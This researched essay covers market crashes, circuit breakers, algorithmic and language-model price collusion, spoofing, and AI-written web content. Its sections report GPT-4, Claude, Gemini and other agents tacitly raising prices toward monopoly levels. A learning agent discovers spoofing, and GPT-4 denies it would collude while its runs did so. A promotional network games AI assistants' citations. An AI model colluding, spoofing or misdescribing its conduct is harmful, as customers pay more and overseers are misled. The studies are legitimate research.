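In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied May 6 and the three days before it using the confidential audit trail of the E-mini market, which records the account on each side of every trade. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings close to zero. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, about 190 of which were active on an average day.

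The fast traders' holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. Their combined holdings stayed below 6,000, while Waddell & Reed was selling 75,000. The program sold an average of 2,700 contracts a minute, so it could have filled that capacity in a little over two minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices moved. The Market Makers traded differently on May 6 than on the previous days, but the fast traders kept their usual pattern as prices fell. They tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices dropped significantly further. The study can't establish which caused which, and it covers only completed trades, so it can't show how many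 offers the fast traders withdrew.

A market can collapse even if no one panics, though. Suppose 16 firms each limit themselves to holding 250 contracts. The limit is prudent, since a 5 percent fall costs the holder about $2,500 per contract, and on a normal day it does no harm because other buyers soon arrive. But once a large seller has sold the firms 4,000 contracts, all 16 are at their limits, and none can buy another contract without selling one first. If no outside buyers have appeared, each firm can sell only to another firm that is also at its limit, at a lower price. No one is left who can hold what the seller is selling, even though every firm is following the same rule as the day before.

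A different group, which Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders, absorbed most of the excess selling. Many of them were probably buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. This is ordinarily a useful service, but on May 6 it carried the selling pressure from the Chicago futures market into the stock market.

### Other explanations for the crash

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of helping to cause the crash through spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's software kept between $170 million and more than $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini book on May 6, which made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders. The software changed them more than 81,000 times to keep them a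 few steps away from the current price, so that hardly any would trade. Sarao admitted that this contributed to an extreme imbalance in the book, pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, and faced more than $38 million in penalties. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The admission is weak evidence about what caused the crash, because Sarao made it while settling charges that originally carried a maximum of 380 years in prison. The timing also counts against the accusation, since Sarao's program canceled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every change to the order book and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relation to later price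 movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and think unsettled markets and the Waddell & Reed sale are enough to explain it. They concede that some trading programs may have reacted to the distant orders, since nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen blame the crash on broken links between markets. American shares trade on a dozen or so exchanges, and arbitrage normally lets a seller on one exchange indirectly reach buyers on all of them. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different exchanges had drifted apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. At one point E-mini contracts were on sale for more than 1 percent less than buyers were offering for SPY. Firms that normally race each other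 for half a price step had not taken this far larger profit. Selling into this gap cost Waddell & Reed an estimated $99 million to $230 million. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* calls the evidence for this explanation "suggestive", and arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already behaving strangely.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for traders to withdraw. Reports of SPY trades began to arrive late as the crash started, so many screens showed increasingly outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and prices began to recover almost immediately. The researchers call this finding preliminary because heavy trading may have caused the delay.

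These explanations are compatible. A large sale could have overwhelmed the fast traders, and late data and broken links could then have kept other buyers away. None of these explanations involves a large number of small agents causing the crash. About 6,000 of the 15,000 accounts in the E-mini belonged to small traders, who together did less than 1 percent of the trading. The accounts that mattered belonged to one very large seller and a few dozen fast firms whose limits were far too small to absorb its sale. Small investors' automatic sales probably worsened the fall in individual shares, but only after the futures had fallen.

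### August 2007

Three years earlier, in the week of August 6, 2007, many quantitative funds suffered record losses in a slower collapse. These funds use computers to rank companies on measures such as how cheap their shares are, then buy the highest-ranked and bet against the lowest-ranked. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded its money back. Other funds owned much the same stocks, so their holdings lost value too.

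Borrowing then spread losses from one fund to others. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money and has borrowed enough to own $800 million of stock. If another fund's selling lowers the price of those stocks by 2 percent, the fund loses $16 million, leaving it with $84 million of investors' money and $784 million of stock. To bring its holdings back to eight times its investors' money, it has to sell $112 million of stock. Ten such funds would sell $1.12 billion, mostly of the same shares, which would lower prices again and force more sales.

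In a fuller study in 2011, Khandani and Lo used simulated portfolios built on five common measures to trace the selling to a brief burst on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. From August 8, firms that usually bought when others were selling also appear to have withdrawn their money, as the intermediaries did in 2010. This evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated portfolios, not the funds' own records, but it fits the pattern of the losses well and explains why they fell on funds that had no dealings with each other.

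August 2007 is a better example of correlated action than the flash crash. The funds had studied the same historical data, found the same patterns and bought the same shares. They didn't coordinate, and each might have thought its method was its own. The collapse also took days, so slowing traders down by a few milliseconds would not have prevented it.

### Pauses and price limits

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, said that its safeguards had worked as designed on May 6. Supporters of circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading when prices move too far, now usually cite the five-second pause. The pause may have contributed less to the recovery than it gets credit for, because the recovery also coincided with the relabeling of late trade reports. Still, a pause gives traders time to check their data and buyers time to arrive.

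US regulators soon extended pauses to individual stocks. Under the rules that replaced those first pauses, most large stocks can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes for most of the day. If a stock stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Accenture could not have fallen to one cent in three minutes under these rules. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day and again at 13 percent, and it closes for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, but a pause can't bring prices back when they have fallen for a good reason, as they had in the pandemic.

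Trading pauses can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused individual securities more than 1,200 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold a basket of shares, which traders struggled to price when some of the shares weren't trading. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after falling prices triggered them on two of the first four trading days. Traders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it begins, so a limit that everybody knows can lead many of them to sell at once.

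Some later accidents began with a single mistake of the kind that checks inside one firm can prevent. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after installing faulty software. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion, and the bank sold $1.4 billion before canceling the rest. The sales briefly pushed down share prices across Europe.

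Programs that respond alike to the same event are harder to guard against. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share prices dropped and recovered within minutes. On a single day in October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money, as falling prices triggered forced sales that lowered prices further. Like the quantitative funds of 2007, the traders had borrowed to make similar bets, but this time software did the selling without anyone deciding to sell.

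In *Market liquidity* (IESE Business School, July 2026), the economists Xavier Vives and Giovanni Cespa trace the 2010 crash to the market losing its ability to absorb large orders, which they link to traders' limited view of what others are buying and selling. A buyer who sees only a falling price can't tell a large but harmless sale from bad news that others have already heard, so the safe response is to stay out. Waddell & Reed could have reassured buyers by announcing its sale in advance, but that would also have given every fast trader a reason to sell first.

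## Prices raised or distorted without an agreement

Shops, gas stations and landlords also use programs that track competitors' prices and respond to them, usually within minutes or days instead of milliseconds. In a 2015 sample of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing. Such programs can keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, which economists call tacit collusion. Each seller keeps its price up because it expects the others to match any cut.

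### Why neither seller cuts the price

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to supply. The table gives their profits per round in the demand model that most experiments with pricing programs use.

| | B charges $1.92 | B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $1.92** | A earns $33.75, B earns $33.75 | A earns $11.83, B earns $36.57 |
| **A charges $1.47** | A earns $36.57, B earns $11.83 | A earns $22.17, B earns $22.17 |

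A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. If the sellers met only once, each would do better at $1.47 whatever the other did, so both would charge about that, the competitive price.

Over repeated rounds, A can lose more from a price cut than it gains. If A cuts its price to $1.47, it gains $2.82 in that round. If B then matches the cut for even one round, A earns $11.58 less than it would have at the old price. Cutting is even less attractive when a program checks its rival's price every few minutes, because the extra customers disappear almost at once.

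At the monopoly price, the two sellers together earn $23 more per round than at the competitive price, and their customers are $39 worse off, for an externality ratio of about 1.7. Most of the customers' loss is a transfer to the sellers, but $16 of it benefits nobody, because about 21 of every 94 purchases no longer happen.

### Learning by trial and error

The experiment that started most of the current debate used very simple programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two of them compete in the market above. Each could choose among 15 prices. It kept a list of 3,375 values, one for every combination of the two sellers' last prices and its own next price. After each round it updated one of them:

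new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit this round + 0.95 × best value available next round)

The learning rate, a, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their lists. They had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

Across 1,000 sessions, the programs' profits averaged 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both had been charging $1.78, the other program dropped its price to about $1.54 in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs that couldn't punish a cut, because they had no memory of past prices, priced close to the competitive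 level.

At typical settings, this learning took about 850,000 rounds, or eight years at one round every five minutes, so one objection is that it is too slow to matter. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

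A deeper objection is that high prices in a simulation don't by themselves prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that programs settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too early, and that forcing them to experiment more lowers prices. If so, a seller with better software could profit by undercutting them. The punishments in the 2020 experiment are good evidence that more than bad learning was going on, and in about half of the sessions each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's.

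### German gas stations

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the study relied on adoption decisions by each station's brand headquarters.

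Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. Lower costs or better demand predictions alone can't easily explain this, because a lone adopter or a station without competitors should then have gained too. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted, which would add about 2 cents to a margin of 8 cents a liter. They inferred adoption instead of observing it and couldn't see what the programs were doing, but their evidence is much closer to real markets than any simulation.

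### Language models as price setters

Language models need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told each to maximize its user's long-run profit. The agents received the last 100 rounds of prices and their own sales, and could leave notes for themselves. They couldn't message each other and weren't told how demand worked.

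Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and small differences in the instructions mattered considerably. When agents were told that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was $1.69. When they were instead reminded not to undermine profitability, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, the average price under the second instructions was $1.79 with the much newer GPT-5.2. Profits were 43 percent of the way to the monopoly level, a weaker effect than with GPT-4 but still a large one.

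To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, and notes that recommended undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents retaliated only weakly. Even with the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent cut its price in the next round by only about 10 cents for each dollar its competitor's price fell. That was too little to make a price cut unprofitable in the example above, although the response to a large, sudden cut might be stronger. The high prices seem to have depended more on both agents' reluctance to cut than on punishment.

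*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and to models from four companies. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so the results may not apply to stronger models. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| Models setting the four prices | Profit gain (0% = competitive, 100% = monopoly) | Average price |
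|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would because their prices drifted so high that customers left. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. In both cases, customers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

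Even two fixed pricing rules can produce absurd prices. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes how two Amazon booksellers priced a book about flies in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times its competitor's, and the other's set its price at 1.270589 times. Together the rules raised prices by 26.6 percent a day, until one copy was listed at $23,698,655.93. Presumably nobody bought it, so the harm was slight. A milder version of the same error in the price of something people have to buy would be harder to notice and would cost them more.

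### False orders and cautious trading

Traders can also move prices by misleading each other's programs, for example through spoofing, which Navinder Singh Sarao admitted to after the 2010 crash. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $10.02, but the best offer to buy is $10.00. The trader places large buy orders at slightly lower prices. Other programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their own offers. The trader then sells at $10.02, receiving $20 more than at the original price, and cancels the buy orders.

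In quote stuffing, a firm deliberately causes congestion by sending and canceling thousands of orders in a burst, so that competitors' computers, or the exchange's, fall behind in processing them. The firm knows which orders are its own and can ignore them.

Both practices damage a shared resource, because the order book is useful only while most orders are sincere. One spoofer takes a few dollars from whoever believed the false orders. If many traders spoofed, programs would learn to ignore the order book and spoofing would become unprofitable, but honest orders would no longer carry information either.

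A program that seeks only profit may discover spoofing, the placing of orders one intends to cancel, without being told to. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), the computer scientist David Byrd put a simple learning agent in a simulated stock market, and it found that spoofing was its most profitable strategy. This is a single simulation, and spoofing works only against traders who treat the orders they see as genuine. But the result raises a legal difficulty, because the US ban on spoofing depends on whether the trader intended to cancel. Cancelled orders alone don't prove that intent, since honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, and the owner of a program that learned to spoof may not have intended it to.

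Programs can also learn to trade less aggressively, to each other's benefit. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by a cent, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys about 33,000 shares and earns about $11,100. If each stops at 25,000, each earns $12,500. The sellers get less, and the price ends up 50 cents below the share's true value instead of 33.

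Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that learning programs in a simulated market reach a collusive outcome without agreement, communication or intent. In some conditions, the programs trade cautiously until a price movement suggests that another trader is trading aggressively, and then do the same. In others, as Hadfield and Koh explain, the caution comes from a learning error. A program tries a large trade, loses money because random orders move the price against it, and rarely tries one again. The programs all profit when they all make this error.

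Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion means having a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement makes no sense. Economists use the word more broadly, for rewards and punishments that keep prices away from the competitive level. The objection is stronger when the programs only made the same mistake, but the people who trade with them lose money in both cases.

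Dou and colleagues' programs could not have learned to spoof, because the simulation allowed only market orders, which trade immediately. Yang (2025) notes this restriction in discussion slides with the same title. The conduct a profit-seeking program learns therefore depends partly on what the market's rules allow.

### More sellers usually means less harm

Each additional spammer adds to the readers' burden, but an additional independent seller usually makes high prices harder to maintain. Suppose n sellers offer identical products and share a monopoly profit M equally. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes all of M for one round and, if the others retaliate permanently, earns nothing afterward. If a dollar earned next round is worth d dollars today, keeping the price high pays only if

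(M/n) / (1 − d) ≥ M, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep prices high without an agreement, sellers must value next round's dollar at no less than 50 cents today if there are two of them, 75 cents if there are four and 99 cents if there are a hundred. Programs that change prices daily could easily meet even the last condition, because a day's interest is tiny. In practice, it is harder for all hundred to settle on similar prices and resist undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that this is harder still when sellers differ in patience, because the least patient one has the strongest reason to cut its price.

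The experiments also mostly show less collusion with more sellers. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit gain fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Early experiments with people often found tacit collusion with two sellers and almost never with four or more, though later results were less clear-cut. In the demand model above, with two sellers, the best single price cut raises a seller's profit by about a fifth. In Lee's version with four sellers, a cut to $1.50 raises it by 70 percent.

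Shared software could weaken this protection. Four Claude sellers kept prices near the monopoly level, whereas prices were close to competitive with one seller of each model. But Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall, and the result for one of each is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. Prices seem to depend more on which models set them than on whether the models are the same.

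A shared pricing vendor is a more direct threat. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes how a vendor can become the hub of a collusive arrangement among the sellers that use its software. If one vendor recommends rents for half the apartments in a city, it can take into account that a discount in one building draws tenants from another client's building. A hundred small landlords who accept its recommendations may then price almost like one large landlord. Each landlord is still a mildly profit-seeking agent, but the harm depends on the vendor and would largely disappear if its clients set their rents separately.

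A couple of extra cents a liter in a town with two gas stations does little harm to any one driver, but the harm can add up when the same software raises prices in many towns at once. The German evidence suggests that a single station using its own pricing method is enough to keep margins from rising, so a third station that did this would help drivers in its town.

### What the law forbids

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement. In the United States, the main rule against price fixing covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, so a seller that watches a competitor's price and matches it does not break it. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in Gibson v. Cendyn that Las Vegas hotels had not broken the rule merely by licensing the same pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or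 coercing others to follow its prices, but does not ban parallel pricing by independent programs.

The largest disputes concern RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Renters and governments accused the company of helping landlords fix prices. The federal government settled its case. In the renters' case, a federal court has approved a settlement of nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. These settlements leave open how a court would have judged the software. A group of states is still pursuing its own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has vacated the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's suit.

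None of these cases covers two shopkeepers who each tell a separate AI agent to maximize profit. The shopkeepers would probably not break US antitrust law, even if their customers paid nearly the monopoly price. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that they need to understand how their pricing technology works. Asking the model is not enough to gain that understanding. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

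## Web pages made to rank in search engines

A shopper who distrusts one seller's price or claims can look elsewhere, usually starting with a search engine. The first page of results shows about ten links, and few people look much further. Publishers compete hard for those places, and tailoring a page to the search engine's ranking software is often cheaper than improving the page itself.

### Signs of quality

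Search engines generally order pages by relevance and importance, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019). They estimate relevance mainly from the words on a page, especially in its title and headings. The best-known measure of importance, PageRank, counts the links a page receives and gives more weight to links from pages that many others link to. Neither measure tests whether a page is accurate or useful, but both worked well at first because useful pages tended to contain relevant words and attract links. People linked to pages that had helped them, and a reviewer who had tried ten vacuum cleaners had plenty to write about.

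Once a high rank became valuable, publishers began adding features that raise a page's rank without making it more useful. They buy links, pad articles, repeat popular search phrases and put the current year in the title. Fortune (2024) put the size of the search engine optimization (SEO) industry at $76 billion in 2023. As more poor pages acquire a feature, it becomes a weaker sign of quality, much as employers could no longer use tailored cover letters to identify able applicants. Engineers then change the ranking formula, and publishers study which pages rose and adapt their own.

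Some of the $76 billion pays for useful changes rather than tricks. A descriptive title, for example, helps readers as well as software, and search engines encourage it. But some of the money cancels out, like the spending of Pigou's two rival advertisers, who end up where they started.

### What a page costs and what it earns

A publisher gains from one more page whenever

expected visits × revenue per visit > cost of the page

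These pages earn money from advertisements or affiliate links, which bring in a commission on sales. Suppose, for illustration, that each visit earns 2 cents. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* puts the cost of a human-written article at "hundreds of dollars". At $200, the article needs 10,000 visits to break even. If an AI-written article costs 10 cents, it needs five. A page answering a question that only fifty people will ever ask would earn $1, so it would lose money if a writer were paid $200 for it but would earn ten times its cost if AI wrote it.

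*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found one owner who seems to have made this calculation. Eighteen websites shared a single advertising account, and each covered a narrow subject such as eggs. Together they had more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all of its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. At the invented prices above, that many posts would have cost $58 million to produce with human writers and $29,000 with AI.

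Unlike a spam email, which takes the recipient's time as soon as it arrives, a useless web page does no harm until a search engine shows it in place of a better one. If a reader needs 30 seconds to see that the page is useless, and values an hour at $18, the visit costs the reader 15 cents and earns the publisher 2 cents, for an externality ratio of 7.5. The publisher of the better page also loses 2 cents, but that is a transfer, like the old baker's lost sales. It becomes a net loss if careful publishers earn so little that they stop writing.

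### Why careful publishers may leave

The economist George Akerlof described how this can happen in *The Market for “Lemons”* (1970). A lemon is a bad used car. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. In a dollar version of Akerlof's example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the best remaining cars won't sell, and the average car still for sale is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. This continues until nothing sells.

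Web pages earn money from visits instead of charging readers, and readers visit less when they trust the search results less. Suppose each page on some topic earns $100, plus $300 times the share of pages that are carefully made. (These numbers are invented too.) A carefully made page costs $200 to produce, and a careless one costs $10. If all the pages are carefully made, each earns $400. Once fewer than a third are, each earns less than $200, so careful publishers stop. That lowers the share further, until every page earns $100, which is still ten times what a careless page costs.

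Akerlof pointed out that brand names can prevent this, and readers remember sites that served them well. But this protection works only when publishers want readers to come back. A study by He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1 percent of sites with mostly AI-written text and on 8.6 percent of other sites, which suggests that the AI sites depend on one-off visits. A good name can also pass to a new owner, as with CGS.org, an address that once belonged to a nonprofit center for governmental studies and later hosted generic posts on topics from the weather to tattoos.

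The evidence that publishers have changed their methods is stronger than the evidence that careful publishers have quit. A study by He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that existed before ChatGPT. On 14 percent of the sites, the writing had shifted clearly toward AI text. When the page dates were shuffled, only 1 percent of sites showed such a shift. In Akerlof's terms, this is a loss only if the new text is worse, which the study didn't test.

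### A year of product searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of the contest between search engines and publishers, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it ended in September 2023, before AI writing was so widespread. The study ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. It did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October. For comparison, it ran the same searches on a simple research engine that matches words and ignores most other signals.

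Pages with affiliate links made up 29 percent of Google's results, 42 percent of Bing's and 41 percent of DuckDuckGo's, against 18 percent for the research engine. The 18 percent is a fairer baseline than the 2.35 percent in the large web collection that the research engine searches, because most pages in that collection aren't reviews. It is still imperfect, because the research engine found fewer reviews than the other engines. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, were longer and used more repetitive wording.

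Google changed its ranking formula several times during the year. Review spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of a change, and the number of affiliate links per page fell and then slowly rose again. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent. Google's results also contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the start, so the answer to the question in the paper's title is not simply yes. But the vocabulary of the results grew more repetitive on all the engines. The sites that newly entered Google's top 30 were most often magazines, including some established ones that had added a low-quality review section.

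Bevendorff and colleagues studied one commercially attractive kind of search in one language. They inferred quality from wording and links and did not ask readers whether the pages had helped. A dull, repetitive review by someone who had tested the product would score badly on their measures. They provide strong evidence that money influences which pages rank highly, but weaker evidence of how much readers lose as a result.

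### How much AI writing exists and how much people see

About half of new English-language articles are now written mainly by AI, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. The true figure may be lower because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

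The share is smaller among all pages, old and new, but it is still rising. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of pages in the archive contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. If the AI-written share of new pages stayed flat at half, the share of all pages would still rise toward half. But that alone wouldn't make the rise speed up, so other kinds of pages, such as small businesses' own sites, may be catching up with articles.

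These estimates are rough. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 33 percent a month later. Both teams used the same archive and the same free detector. Visokay and colleagues correct for pages that the detector misses and leave out pages with very little text, but this may not explain the whole gap. Free detectors also miss much of what newer models write. When He and Govindan generated test sites with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, their method identified none of them.

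Most of this text is in places that few people visit. Sites with few links from elsewhere account for about four-fifths of the increase since 2021. The pages that search engines and AI assistants actually show contain less of it:

| What researchers counted | When | Share mainly AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| New English articles (Graphite) | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Articles in Google's first two pages of results (Graphite) | June 2025 | 14% |
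| Articles ranked first on Google (Graphite) | June 2025 | 7% |
| Articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited (Graphite) | 2025 | 18% |
| Websites in Bing's results for how-to searches (He and Govindan) | February to August 2025 | 13.6% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) got a similar result in *Synthetic Sources?* when they asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16 percent of the sources the tools cited were AI-generated.

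Google seems to do more than Bing to keep such pages low in its results. On Bing, sites with mostly AI text had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and 44 percent of searches returned at least one mostly AI site in the top ten. Graphite suspects that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because publishers noticed that the articles didn't rank well. That would make sense, because even a 10-cent page loses money if nobody visits it. But Graphite sells advice on search rankings. A low rank also doesn't prove that Google penalizes AI writing, since sites that publish a lot of it may be newer and have fewer links.

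AI-written text isn't necessarily bad for readers, either. Many of the sites that He and Govindan identified belong to businesses such as plumbers and clinics, whose visitors mainly want to book an appointment. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements, although most American adults in their survey believed that AI text was making the web less accurate. But AI-written pages were about a third more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were.

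Those plumbers are good examples of mildly profit-seeking agents, and there seem to be many of them. Only about 11 percent of the mostly-AI sites belonged to groups with an identical technical setup, which suggests a common owner, though owners can hide such signs. But the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of pages. It would take more than 9,600 plumbers with 30 posts each to produce as many pages as the owner of the eighteen sites.

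### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced three rules against practices that had become more common. One covers "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. It applies no matter how the publisher makes the pages, and Google tells site owners that AI can be useful for researching a topic and structuring original content. Another rule covers buying expired web addresses for their old reputation, as may have happened with CGS.org.

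The third concerns outside material that an established site hosts mainly so that the material will rank well. In most of the world, Google may penalize such pages after a human review. In the European Economic Area, it exempts them from that penalty but may rank them separately from the rest of the site.

Nobody outside Google has isolated the effect of these rules. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared results from October 2023 with results from March 2024, after five major updates. Only 36 percent of the links for a typical search remained in March, but the average quality of the sites had hardly changed. This suggests that an update can change the results without improving them, but the comparison ended just as the new rules arrived. Graphite found that 12 percent of the articles in Google's results were AI-written in May 2024 and 14 percent in June 2025, using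 different detectors, so the rules didn't produce an obvious drop. Holding the share roughly steady may still be a success, because AI's share of new articles was growing for part of that time.

Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026. Search quality has meanwhile become harder for outsiders to check. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September, Google has been serving altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings. By one estimate, this affected 5 to 20 percent of the result pages that tracking companies collected, depending on the company. Google is entitled to do this because it has long prohibited automated rank checking, but independent studies of search quality depend on collecting results in much the same way.

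### Writing for AI assistants

An AI assistant that searches the web gives its user one answer instead of ten links, so sellers now try to get the assistant to name their product. The trade calls this practice generative engine optimization. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients. The 1,985 accounts they analyzed had published about 466,000 apparent promotions on three platforms, nearly all for ordinary goods and services.

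On Bilibili, the platform studied most closely, the median account had nine followers. The articles don't need human readers as long as an assistant finds them. As Chinese assistants began to search the web, the share of articles written as product rankings or answers to buyers' questions rose from 16 to 57 percent among the main Bilibili accounts between 2024 and 2025.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the questions that the articles claim to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the pages that the assistants cited. The figure rises to 20 percent when it includes copies on other sites and every page that names the client, some of which are genuine coverage. Answers to a second set of questions named the client 52 percent of the time and a leading competitor 68 percent of the time. For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts had published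 1,185 articles, many of which called it the "king" of road bikes. Baidu's assistant repeated the title in two of three tries. Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion.

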